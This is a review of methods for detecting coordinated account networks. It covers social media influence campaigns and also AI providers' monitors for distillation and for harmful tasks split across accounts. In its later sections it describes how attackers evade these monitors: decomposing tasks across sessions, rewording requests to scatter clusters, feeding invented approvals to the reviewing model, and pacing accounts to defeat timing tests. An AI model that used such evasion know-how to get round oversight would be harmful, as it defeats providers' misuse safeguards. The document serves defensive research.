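Outside researchers cannot see login records, but they can compare public posts. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) first guess what a campaign's accounts would have in common, such as images, links or hashtags. They list the items each account used and connect accounts with similar lists. They then discard the weaker connections and treat each group of accounts still connected as a possible campaign.

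Popular items would connect almost everyone, so some versions of the method give them less weight. One common formula weights each item by the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. Among 10,000 accounts, a post that 5,000 shared gets a weight of about 0.7, while one that 10 shared gets about 6.9.

The researchers tried the method on five sets of Twitter data:

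| What the accounts had in common | Data | What the method found |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames that passed from one account to another | 54 million queries to a bot-detection service | 7,879 accounts, six of which posed as fundraisers for opposing political sides |
| Images | 31,772 tweets about protests in Hong Kong | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| The same sequence of hashtags in one day | Tweets from around the 2018 US midterms | 1,809 accounts, including a gun-control group of 404 on one day |
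| Retweets | 11,669 accounts that discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria | One group for the organisation and one against |
| Posting times | 887,239 accounts that discussed cryptocurrencies | Schemes to inflate prices, but also unrelated spam and advertising |

The method found groups on both sides of two conflicts, but it cannot show whether either side was deceiving anyone. The 404 accounts posted through an app that tweeted at President Trump after gun deaths, and some of their owners may have been supporters who had installed it. Looking for automation would not settle the question either, because in two of the three cases where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts behaved more like people than like bots.

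In three of the five cases, the researchers kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of connections. This rule always leaves some accounts connected, even if they all acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues suggested comparing the connections with what chance would produce. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) made this comparison for seven kinds of coordination in 26 datasets from known influence operations. Its researchers could almost always extract a group whose members acted together significantly more often than expected by chance, but the group's density was a poor guide to how well the method recovered the operation.

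### Fans, activists and parliaments

Coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate properties, as *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out. Campaigners who openly agree on a hashtag and a time to use it are coordinated, but they can be sincere. One person with a single fake account is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody. People can also act alike without coordinating, and many who have never met may share the same video within minutes of a goal. According to the same study, researchers have been good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic or harmful.

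Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested this difficulty. They compared 10 state campaigns from Twitter's archives with four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of users. The data contained more than 160 million tweets. For each community and day, the researchers built six networks connecting accounts that, for example, posted the same text, link or hashtag within a minute of each other. They then trained a classifier on the size and connectedness of these networks.

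The table gives the results for networks that combined a week of activity. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Test | Campaigns and ordinary communities in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later activity by the same campaigns and communities | 5 and 15 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| New campaigns and communities | 5 and 15 | 0.602 | 0.877 | 0.709 |
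| New campaigns and communities | 2 and 18 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.397 |

The classifier could recognise a campaign it had already seen, but it raised many false alarms when looking for new ones. The middle row implies that it flagged roughly 20% to 30% of the activity from unfamiliar ordinary communities. If only 1 community in 1,000 were a campaign, it would raise at least 200 false alarms for every campaign it caught.

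Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook an ordinary community for a campaign. On three of those days, the community was reacting to an event. Members of Congress posted together about the State of the Union address and a declaration of national emergency, and British MPs about Remembrance Sunday. The researchers found no such explanation for the other seven days, so checking a calendar of public events would not have prevented most of these errors.

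The campaigns also differed from each other. Some posted identical text for months and then switched to sharing links, while others used the same mix of tactics throughout. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares campaign accounts with control accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time, and shows similar variety. A Chinese campaign stood out from the controls in the pattern of its actions, while a Venezuelan and a Spanish campaign stood out in their content. A detector that relies on one measure will probably miss campaigns that differ from ordinary users in another.

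### Campaigns run by AI agents

Copied text is a weaker clue now that language models can word the same point differently for every account in a campaign. Detectors that judge accounts one at a time are also less reliable against accounts run by language models. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detectors, cites an earlier experiment, BotSim, in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network of such accounts.

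Coordination may be harder to hide than automation. AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even when no human directs them, according to research cited in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). An operator could still instruct agents to avoid such patterns. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of agents that adapt by imitating human social behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used, so most evidence about detecting them comes from simulations.

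Over about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of AI agents with no known political purpose posted on a small German-language wiki. They described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research. Investigators from a group called the Nightingale Collective established from the agents' own posts that they had coordinated. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) tried to measure the extent of this coordination. The first analysis connected agents that had edited the same page at around the same time, and compared the resulting network with randomised ones. The p-value was about 0.0005, meaning that randomised data would produce a result this strong only about once in 2,000 tries.

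The researchers concluded that this figure was misleading and identified four pitfalls in such tests. Random shuffling can remove ordinary reasons for similar timing along with any coordination. For instance, if many agents receive similar tasks at the same hour, they may edit the same page at around the same time without communicating. A very low p-value then shows only that the agents did not act at random.

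### What carries over to AI providers

AI providers can also judge a group of accounts by its behaviour when no single request breaks a rule. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company looks at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions. In one case, Korean-language operators were developing malware. Many of their accounts were active in the same narrow periods, but each had its own job, such as converting a browser extension or setting up a private network. Their timing resembled the lockstep behaviour on Facebook, but a search for accounts with similar requests might have missed them.

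CopyCatch and SynchroTrap work because the fake accounts have to converge on the same thing, such as the Page of a customer who bought Likes. An operator who splits a task across accounts doesn't need them to converge, because each account can ask about a different part and the operator can combine the answers elsewhere. Distillation even benefits from varied questions, although its operators sometimes reuse an instruction, as in the campaigns Anthropic found. Network addresses and payment details may be the only things the accounts share.

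Innocent coordination is at least as much of a problem for AI providers as for social media platforms. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, calls it the benign-coordination barrier. Students with the same homework send similar questions, and a company's scripts send one template from several accounts. A detector that looks for unusual groups can catch a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than that week's most unusual innocent group. Khilar tested this on real chatbot conversations and added groups of 3 or 10 accounts that were running a standard set of maths questions to evaluate a model. These groups set off the detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. A provider therefore needs to measure how its ordinary customers coordinate before it decides what counts as suspicious.

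Providers also have fewer people who can help them. Posts on Facebook and Twitter are public, so FireEye could report a network that Facebook had missed, and Vargas and colleagues could test a detector without working for Twitter. Conversations with a model are private, so outsiders may see a fake post or a piece of malware that a model produced, but not the requests behind it. The provider sees the requests but often cannot confirm what happened afterwards. OpenAI could link one group of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the criminals had posted evidence of their work on Telegram, but it could not verify what they did with the code. Chatbot users also have no friends or followers on the service, so defences that look for fake accounts at the edges of a social network cannot be used.

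Finally, Facebook could wait for SynchroTrap to analyse a week of activity at a time, because it could delete fake Likes after finding them. But an AI provider cannot take back answers it has already given, even if it bans the account. The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a detector that needed a week of data would have let about 20 million answers through before its first alarm.

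## How can a provider tell that different accounts have the same operator?

Accounts in one campaign can send requests on unrelated subjects and still share a payment card, computer or software. Providers already record much of this information to charge customers and run the service, and they can compare it across accounts where the law allows. Two accounts that match may have the same operator, or their users may only share an employer or a university.

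| Evidence | What a match may reveal | Innocent causes of the same match |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card or bank account | One person or organisation pays for the accounts | A company's shared card, a family |
| Network address | The accounts connect from one place or through one proxy | A university, office or mobile network |
| Device | Someone uses the accounts on the same phone or computer | A library computer, a second-hand phone |
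| Sign-up pattern | Someone created the accounts together, perhaps with a program | A class or company that enrols everyone in one morning |
| Request timing | One program spreads requests over the accounts | A company that divides its own work among several accounts |
| Software traits, such as a rare operating system version | Someone set up the accounts' machines in the same way | An IT department that installs the same software on every laptop |

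Operators reuse resources across accounts because replacing them takes money and time. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes two constraints on attackers on Alipay, a Chinese payment service. Devices are expensive, so attackers run many accounts on a few of them, and campaigns have deadlines, so the accounts tend to be active in short bursts. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) reports similar reuse among spammers on Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. On an average day, the spammers had about 50 times as many accounts as hijacked computers to run them on, so many accounts had to share an IP address.

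### Catching accounts at sign-up

BotGraph first looks for a sudden rise in sign-ups from one IP address. A university's proxy may produce many new accounts, but usually at a fairly steady rate, so the program compares each address's sign-ups with that address's own history. It could still mistake a rise in sign-ups during the first week of term for an attack. This step alone caught more than 20 million accounts in two months.

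WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, links new accounts before they are used. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes its system, Ianus, which uses only sign-up data. The clues include shared addresses, phone numbers and devices, as well as oddities such as late-night sign-ups, according to the survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025). Ianus flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts, and WeChat's security team judged over 96% of those it checked to be fake.

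That precision depends on how common fake accounts were. At 96% precision, Ianus correctly flagged about 384,000 of every million new accounts as fake and wrongly flagged about 16,000. At most 616,000 of the million were real, so the false positive rate was at least 2.6%. If only 1 new account in 10,000 were fake, the same false positive rate would give a precision below 0.4%, even if Ianus caught every fake.

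### A graph of accounts and attributes

A provider can combine its clues in a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Some points stand for accounts and others for attributes, such as a particular card or address. Each account is linked to every attribute it has used. Two accounts that have used the same card are therefore two links apart, and a program can replace that path with a direct link between them.

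Rare attributes should count for more. The logarithmic weight that some of the Twitter studies gave to shared posts works here too. Among 10 million accounts, a card held by 3 accounts has weight ln(10,000,000/3), or about 15, while an address used by 40,000 has weight ln(10,000,000/40,000), or about 5.5.

An unrelated account has a 40,000 in 10 million, or 1 in 250, chance of using the address. For an account with the same operator, the chance is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio of a match is at most 250. By Bayes' rule, if the prior odds that two accounts share an operator are 1 to 10,000, a matching address can raise them to at most 1 to 40, while a matching card could raise them to about 333 to 1.

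Like suspicion scores, the weights can be added only if the matches are independent. Three shared addresses like this one would total 16.6, more than the card's weight, but a university may have a dozen addresses that all its students use. BotGraph therefore counts all shared addresses within one network as a single match.

The rarity of a shared attribute also doesn't show how suspicious the sharing is. Three colleagues with one company card get a weight of 15, while a phone that 5,000 accounts have used gets only 7.6. A provider therefore has to consider the type of attribute as well as how many accounts share it, since thousands of accounts are normal behind one network address but not on one phone.

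### How one address can join thousands of strangers

If a provider ignores the weights and treats every connected set of accounts as one operator, the address with 40,000 accounts creates about 800 million linked pairs and puts all 40,000 accounts in one group. If one account from a campaign of 50 linked accounts logs in there once, the whole campaign joins the group and makes up about 0.1% of it. Banning the group would then ban 40,000 innocent people along with the campaign.

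Even very rare accidental links can join most accounts into one group. Zhao and colleagues use a result from the theory of random graphs, in which every pair of points has the same chance of a link. Only small groups form when accounts average fewer than one link each, but a giant group suddenly appears once the average rises above one. With 10 million accounts, a 1 in 5 million chance of a link between any pair gives each account an average of two links, and about 80% of accounts end up in one group.

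Requiring a minimum weight removes many of these links. With a minimum of 10, an attribute can link accounts by itself only if about 450 or fewer accounts share it, so the card still links accounts but the university address alone does not.

No single threshold suits every campaign, so BotGraph raises it in steps:

1. It links two accounts if they have logged in from at least two of the same networks, and finds the connected groups.
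2. Within each group of more than 100 accounts, it requires one more shared network and finds the groups that remain.
3. It repeats this until the groups are too small to continue.
4. It discards groups whose members do not behave like spammers, then uses the sizes of the remaining groups to decide where one operator's accounts end and another's begin.

The fourth step is necessary because people who travel with their phones can also share several networks. Zhao and colleagues kept a group only if at least 80% of its members sent more than three emails a day, which fewer than 10% of all Hotmail accounts did. Together with the sign-up check, the method found over 26 million spam accounts in two months, with a reported false positive rate of 0.44%. An AI provider has no equally simple second test, because heavy use of a model is not suspicious in itself.

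Another approach looks for groups of accounts that share many attributes instead of one. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) scores a group by dividing the total weight of the links inside it by its number of points (accounts plus attributes). If each link counts as 1, a group of 20 accounts that have all used the same 5 devices has 100 links and 25 points, so its score is 4. The university address and its 40,000 accounts have 40,000 links and 40,001 points, so their score is just under 1. A group that shares only one attribute always scores below 1, however many accounts it contains.

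The program starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the point that contributes least to the score. It then returns the highest-scoring group found along the way, which always scores at least half the maximum possible. An operator can't lower a group's score by adding ordinary activity, because links to points outside the group don't count. On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links, the program found two sets of about 4,000 accounts with 68% of all possible follows between them. Most of the accounts it detected had posted tweets showing that they used services for buying followers.

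Liu and colleagues instead trained a neural network on accounts that Alipay had already judged. For each account, the network combines the activity of other accounts within five steps on the graph, and it learns how much weight to give each of six types of device information. The weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.44. Over four weeks, the network's F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for a simpler method that judged accounts by the size of their connected group. The simpler method did well on the largest groups, one of which had 1,538 accounts, but badly on small ones. One group contained 20 normal accounts and only 7 malicious ones.

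Each day, Alipay treated the 10,000 new accounts with the highest scores as risky, and over 98% of them turned out to be malicious. Up to 200 innocent accounts a day were therefore treated as risky too, and the 98% figure doesn't show how many malicious accounts had lower scores.

### Accounts that take turns

An operator who buys a separate card, address and device for every account may still run them all from one program, in which a part called the dispatcher chooses which account sends the next request. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, November 2026) looks for traces of that program in when each request arrives and when its answer ends.

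Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends another, often from a different account. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one becomes idle, another soon becomes busy. SynchroTrap looks for accounts that act at the same time, but these accounts take turns. Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = variance of the pool's total requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

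For independent customers, R is about 1. For workers that choose accounts at random, it is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M), where p is the share of time each worker is busy and M is the number of accounts. If each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time, R is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2.

A dispatcher that goes through the accounts in a fixed order leaves further traces. It starts a request on one account while the previous account is still receiving its answer, so accounts next to each other on the operator's list tend to be active at the same time. Khilar could reconstruct the list's order from these overlaps. The accounts also receive almost equal numbers of requests.

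Khilar had no records of a known campaign. The first live tests used simulated customers and a small model on one graphics processor. Khilar then took three separate hours of real traffic from the public logs of Chutes, a service that runs openly available models, and added 11 simulated pools. The three hours contained about 2.2 million requests, and Khilar stopped changing the code before opening two of the hours.

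| Task | Result on the Chutes logs |
|---|---|
| Find the rest of a pool within 20 minutes, given 20% of its accounts | AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 for four pools |
| Identify the type of dispatcher | 10 of 11 pools correct in each hour |
| Leave random groups of real accounts unflagged | 192 to 200 of every 200 groups |
| Find a rotating pool without any known accounts | Failed in all three hours |

The method is therefore most useful after another alarm has identified part of a campaign. Even then, a ranking with a high AUC can place many wrong accounts near the top. In an earlier live test with 703 accounts, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the pool contained. Of the accounts taken, 72% were correct for a pool that chose accounts at random, but only 29% were correct for one that chose the least busy account. For agents that kept one account throughout a task, the ranking was no better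 than guessing.

The Chutes logs also contained real accounts that seemed to share a dispatcher. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If a program had assigned the requests at random, the counts would have varied far more. Khilar found a similar group of 56 accounts in another hour, but only after limiting the search to heavy users. Nobody outside Chutes knows who runs either group, and both may be legitimate.

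A provider can test a suspected link more directly by choosing some answers at random and delaying the end of each by a fraction of a second. If requests from other accounts then also arrive late, the same program probably controls them. Because the provider chose which answers to delay, it can calculate exactly how likely such a pattern would be by chance. In two live tests with delays of 0.15 seconds, this method linked separate halves of several pools. None of 50 groups of simulated independent users in either test gave a p-value below 0.01. The method works on ordinary software, but it fails if the operator has prepared for it.

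No timing test can link accounts that each behave like a separate, steady customer, because their records would look the same if they really were separate. Behaving this way may slow the operator down. In simulations with strict request limits and few workers, the best evasion kept 55% to 61% of the original throughput, but with looser limits it kept nearly all of it.

Honest companies also spread work over several accounts, and Khilar's method detected one such simulated company as easily as it detected a misuse campaign. If there were ten honest groups of accounts for every campaign and the method detected both equally well, only 1 in 11 of the groups it flagged would be a campaign.

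### What a simulation can establish

Providers rarely release labelled records of misuse, so Lee simulated them for a paper in September 2026. The simulation first creates a campaign with a goal, a level of skill and a pool of addresses, devices and email domains. It then creates the campaign's accounts (about 12 on average for a distillation campaign) and generates their sessions day by day. The accounts begin with ordinary use and change their behaviour when the platform restricts them.

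Lee compares an active distillation account with a heavy ordinary user. The API in the table is the interface other programs use to access the model.

| Trait | Distillation account | Heavy ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | About 4 | About 5 |
| Requests per session | About 33 | About 25 |
| Average time between requests | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Variation in that time | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
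| Share of sessions through the API | 95% | 25% |

Lee chose these numbers as settings for the simulation, so they reflect its assumptions about distillation rather than the behavior of real distillers. The comparison also depends on the choice of ordinary user. An honest company's software may send API requests at regular intervals, so the traits that separate the two columns could be much less useful for telling a distiller from such a customer.

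Lee trained a detector on the simulated sessions and measured its precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the labels a real safety team might have. In the simulation, investigators confirm only 10% of distillation sessions, after a median delay of about 90 days, and some of the labels are wrong. When the detector correctly flags a session that nobody has confirmed, it counts as a false alarm under the incomplete labels.

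The simulation therefore shows that a good detector can look poor when the labels are incomplete. The detector might not score 0.993 on real traffic, because it relied heavily on request volume, fast registration, and shared devices and addresses, and Lee acknowledges building such patterns into the simulation. Lee also assumed that skilled operators reuse fewer addresses and devices, so the simulation is not evidence that they do.

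### A shared supplier or a shared purpose

Relays make even a correct link hard to interpret. Suppose a relay with 20,000 accounts, about the size of the one Anthropic found, has 2,000 customers, five of whom are distilling the model. A perfect graph would correctly link all 20,000 accounts because they have the same supplier. But if the provider concluded that every customer was distilling the model, it would be wrong about 1,995 of them.

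A provider can also make the opposite error and miss a shared operator. A company that buys access from three relays may appear in three separate groups that have no card, device or dispatcher in common.

Different kinds of evidence can also point to different parties. Sign-up patterns may identify a business that creates accounts in bulk and sells them, payment details may identify the relay that bought them, and timing may identify the program that forwards the requests. None of these necessarily identifies the customer who wrote the prompt.

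Timing can sometimes show whether a pool belongs to a relay. A relay forwards requests whenever its customers send them, so R stays near or above 1 even if the relay uses its accounts in strict rotation. A fixed set of workers that wait for their answers usually gives a much lower R. Khilar's program used this difference to classify the groups of 46 and 56 accounts as relays, but it could not determine what their customers wanted.

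To find one customer's requests among those a relay forwards, a provider needs evidence that remains after forwarding. Metadata sometimes remains, and Anthropic used it to trace accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When it doesn't, the provider has to compare the requests themselves.

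## How can a monitor connect related requests from different accounts?

A monitor can compare requests by meaning. An embedding model converts each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The monitor then looks for similar embeddings across accounts. This works even if the accounts share no payment card, address or dispatcher, but only if the requests in a campaign resemble each other more than they resemble requests from unrelated users.

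### From one user's history to many users'

The approach grew out of a benchmark that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues published in June 2025. Existing safety tests could not show how much an attacker gains by splitting a task. Weak models could already solve many of the test questions, and strong models answered many of the others without objection. The researchers called the gain misuse uplift and defined it as

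uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of a weak model alone

To test whether splitting a question into smaller ones gets around a model's safeguards, researchers needed questions that weak models get wrong, that models with strong safeguards refuse, and that strong models without those safeguards can answer. They generated 4,800 candidates, but only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed every filter. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. A weak model got 50.6% right by breaking each question into smaller ones and combining GPT-5's answers.

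In one tested defence, a language model reads a user's most suspicious prompts together, keeping up to 30 out of as many as 400. Keeping only the latest prompts would be simpler, but a run of ordinary requests would push the suspicious ones out.

In May 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues applied the same idea across accounts. Their monitor keeps a record for each cluster of similar requests, which may come from any number of users.

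### Grouping requests as they arrive

The monitor has to decide about each request before the model acts on it. It works in six steps:

1. An ordinary per-session monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into an embedding, e.
3. The program compares e with the centre of every existing cluster.
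4. If even the nearest centre is too far away, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest cluster, and the program updates that cluster's centre.
5. The program stores the request and its score with the cluster, unless the cluster already holds a copy.
6. If the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. Otherwise the request goes through.

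The comparison in the third step uses the inner product e · c, where c is a cluster's centre. For lists of numbers scaled to length 1, this is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. With M clusters, the routing rule is

join the cluster j with the largest e · cⱼ if that value is at least τ; otherwise open cluster M + 1 with centre e

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.7. A request with similarities of 0.82 and 0.41 to two cluster centres joins the first cluster, while one with similarities of 0.55 and 0.41 starts a new cluster. Setting τ too low groups unrelated people together, and setting it too high splits a campaign across many clusters. The researchers used separate data to tune τ and a second threshold for merging clusters that keep receiving the same requests.

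A cluster triggers a review when its k highest scores each exceed a set minimum and add up to more than a set total. Suppose k is 5, the minimum is 0.4 and the total is 2.5. Five sessions that each score 0.55 add up to 2.75 and trigger a review, though none would alone. One session that scores 0.95 and four that score 0.1 add up to only 1.35, so they do not.

The monitor uses the sum only to trigger a closer review. A language model then makes the final decision using the text, score and identifier of each stored session. It is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities. The model can therefore still clear an innocent group whose sum triggered the review, which a rule based on the sum alone could not do.

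### Why the monitor uses cluster centres

A provider could instead compare each new request with every earlier session, or periodically sort all past sessions into clusters, as Anthropic's research tool Clio does. With N past sessions and embeddings of d numbers, one full comparison takes about dN multiplications, and sorting everything again takes about dN². For the clustering monitor, the cost of a request is

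T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

O(1) is the fixed amount of computation the per-session monitor uses. The next term covers comparing the request with M cluster centres and ranking the results. C is the computation needed to call the language model on a group, and q is 1 if the request triggers that call and 0 otherwise.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the service has 10 million past sessions in 10,000 clusters. Comparing a request with all the cluster centres takes about 10 million multiplications, while comparing it with all the sessions takes 10 billion. Sorting all the sessions into clusters again would take about 10¹⁷ multiplications, and the provider would have to repeat this for each new request to stay up to date.

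About 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the per-session monitor alone. Almost all of the added delay was in the remaining 1%, where the language model had to read a group of sessions.

### Results on simulated traffic

The attacks were the split hacking exercises described earlier, in which a weaker model divides the work among stronger agents. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues mixed 50 such tasks with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations from records of coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge, so the difference between them is not due to a stronger judge. The experiment's policy banned exploit exercises and allowed ordinary programming and defensive security work.

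| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Per-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Per-session | 85% | 9.01% |

Grouping caught about 11 percentage points more campaigns at the same false positive rate, or the same share of campaigns with less than half the false alarms. A campaign counted as caught if even one request was refused, so an operator might still have received many of the answers.

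The researchers therefore also counted how many steps an attacker took before the first refusal. Against a per-session monitor, a distributed attack could carry out nearly the whole exploit before it was detected, while an attack split up within one conversation had typically only just gained access when it was detected. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the 99th percentile of this count was 25.4 steps for the cross-account monitor, about a third lower than the 37.2 for the per-session one. Part of this reduction comes from catching more campaigns, since every step of a missed campaign is counted. At the same settings, the cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the per-session monitor 68.3%.

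These false positive rates would be a serious problem for a large service. With 10 million harmless conversations a day, a rate of 4.30% would mean refusals in about 430,000 of them. The errors would probably fall unevenly, since a monitor for hacking is more likely to interrupt programmers and security staff than people asking for recipes.

Most alarms would also be false. With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, even a monitor that caught every harmful conversation would be right in only about 40% of its alarms in the experiment's mixture of 100 harmless conversations to 1 harmful one. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 0.7% of its alarms would be right. A provider could reasonably refuse one request or queue a cluster for further checks because of such an alarm, but not ban an account.

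Nobody has published results for traffic in which only 1 part in 10,000 is harmful. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that connecting requests across sessions has less of an advantage over a per-session monitor when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. Providers probably handle a much higher ratio of harmless to harmful traffic than 100 to 1.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

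Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Unlike most real attackers, they knew how the monitor worked and could see the suspicion score and cluster of every request on a dashboard.

The researchers found two weaknesses in this approach. Superficial changes in vocabulary could scatter one attack across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers assigned each request to several related clusters instead of one, removed duplicates, and showed the language model only the most suspicious entries.

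In 644 sessions, attackers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false evidence, such as invented approvals. The monitor caught 528 of these sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which attackers split a task within a single conversation.

Unexpectedly, the monitor in this exercise also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for a wording that works tend to try variants of the same prompt in many sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions, whereas earlier activity in the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens. This finding is relevant to campaigns that send one request in different wordings from different accounts. Such variants are also the easiest for a clustering monitor to find, since they resemble each other by design.

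### Parts of one task that look unrelated

The parts of a split task may look unrelated. Someone who builds a robot may ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and an ordinary embedding model would place these questions far apart. The hacking exercises were easier to connect because their parts all involved the same kind of technical work. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to place requests by goal instead of topic.

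The researchers trained a small general-purpose model to represent requests from the same split task as similar and requests from different tasks as dissimilar. They then used single requests from tasks the model had not seen to search for the other parts of each task. On average, the ten nearest results contained 76.6% of those parts, compared with 71.9% for the best general-purpose model, which had more than 25 times as many parameters. When the researchers reworded the requests, the figures fell to 64.9% for the trained model and 58.8% for the larger one.

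In the full system, a language model reads the new request together with its nearest neighbours and judges whether the task they seem to belong to is harmful. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model detected 52% of the harmful tasks when given one neighbour and 74% when given five. About 91% of its alarms were correct in both cases, but this share would be much lower in traffic where harmful tasks are rare.

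Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, go further and leave out both the account information and the language model. They treat a provider's traffic as one anonymous stream and decide from the embeddings alone. For each fragment i of a harmful task, training minimises

loss(i) = − average over p of log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here p runs over the other fragments of the same task, j runs over everything else in the training batch, including those fragments, and s is the similarity of two embeddings. The constant τ, which is unrelated to the routing threshold above, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one other fragment of the task and one innocent request. If the fragment has similarity 0.8 and the innocent request 0.2, the loss is close to 0. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is about 6.

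Innocent requests appear only in the sum, so training pushes them away from harmful fragments without pulling them towards each other. A version that also clustered innocent requests did far worse. Training also included each complete forbidden request. Even if two fragments have nothing in common, both have some connection to the complete request, which brings them closer together. Without the complete requests, detection was much weaker.

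TwinGate compares each new request with earlier ones in two ways. An ordinary embedding model first checks whether the service has already received nearly the same request. If it has, the new request gets the same verdict. This protects popular harmless questions, which would otherwise form dense groups that look like attacks. If there is no such match, the model trained on goals finds the closest earlier request, and the system refuses the new one if the two are close enough.

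TwinGate stopped at least one fragment in more than 76% of the tasks held back from training, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. On average, the first refusal came at fragment 2.65, so an attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. In a related test, requiring two close matches instead of one reduced recall from 77% to 73%. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Its success rate was at most 18% when it knew the full system and tried to evade it.

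TwinGate's 0.2% rate cannot be compared directly with the clustering monitor's 1.47%, because the first is per request and the second is per conversation. If errors were independent, an innocent conversation of ten requests would have about a 2% chance of at least one refusal at TwinGate's rate.

TwinGate also shows that a provider can compare a request with every stored one, at least over a limited period. Four graphics processors handled more than 1,700 requests a second, with a delay below 0.3 seconds in 99% of cases. One processor could hold about 6 million past requests before the search slowed sharply, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. Storing a month of traffic at that rate would take the memory of about 430 processors. The researchers found that merging similar old requests could shrink the store to a quarter of its size with little loss, so about 110 processors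 would be enough. A large AI company has far more than that, so the hardware requirement alone does not rule out this kind of search.

### Counting components instead of comparing texts

Isak and Dressman track the components of an attack instead of measuring similarity. Experts first list the components of known kinds of attack. A program then marks which components each session produced and combines the marks into one record with a logical OR, so each component counts only once. If one session produces the first of four components and another produces the third, the record goes from 1000 to 1010, or two out of four. The system raises an alarm when the record contains a set share of the components of any listed attack.

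The components don't have to resemble each other, and once the program has recorded one, innocent or repeated sessions can't hide it. When Isak and Dressman tested a detector that compressed a user's history into a summary instead, both kinds of session made it less reliable. But their list covers only attacks that experts thought of in advance, and the record belongs to one user ID. To use it across accounts, a provider would still have to decide which accounts' components to combine.

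### Judging a group once it is assembled

Even a correct group of requests can be hard to judge. Liao and colleagues also gave their language model five requests from the same task, to simulate a perfect search. The 8-billion-parameter model then recognised 77% of the harmful tasks, compared with 74% with the trained search, so better grouping alone would not have helped much in that test. A 14-billion-parameter model recognised 62%, though its alarms were more often correct. Sun, Zhao and colleagues used another model to judge whether small sets of requests completed a forbidden programming task. Catching every set that did meant a false positive rate of 48.3%.

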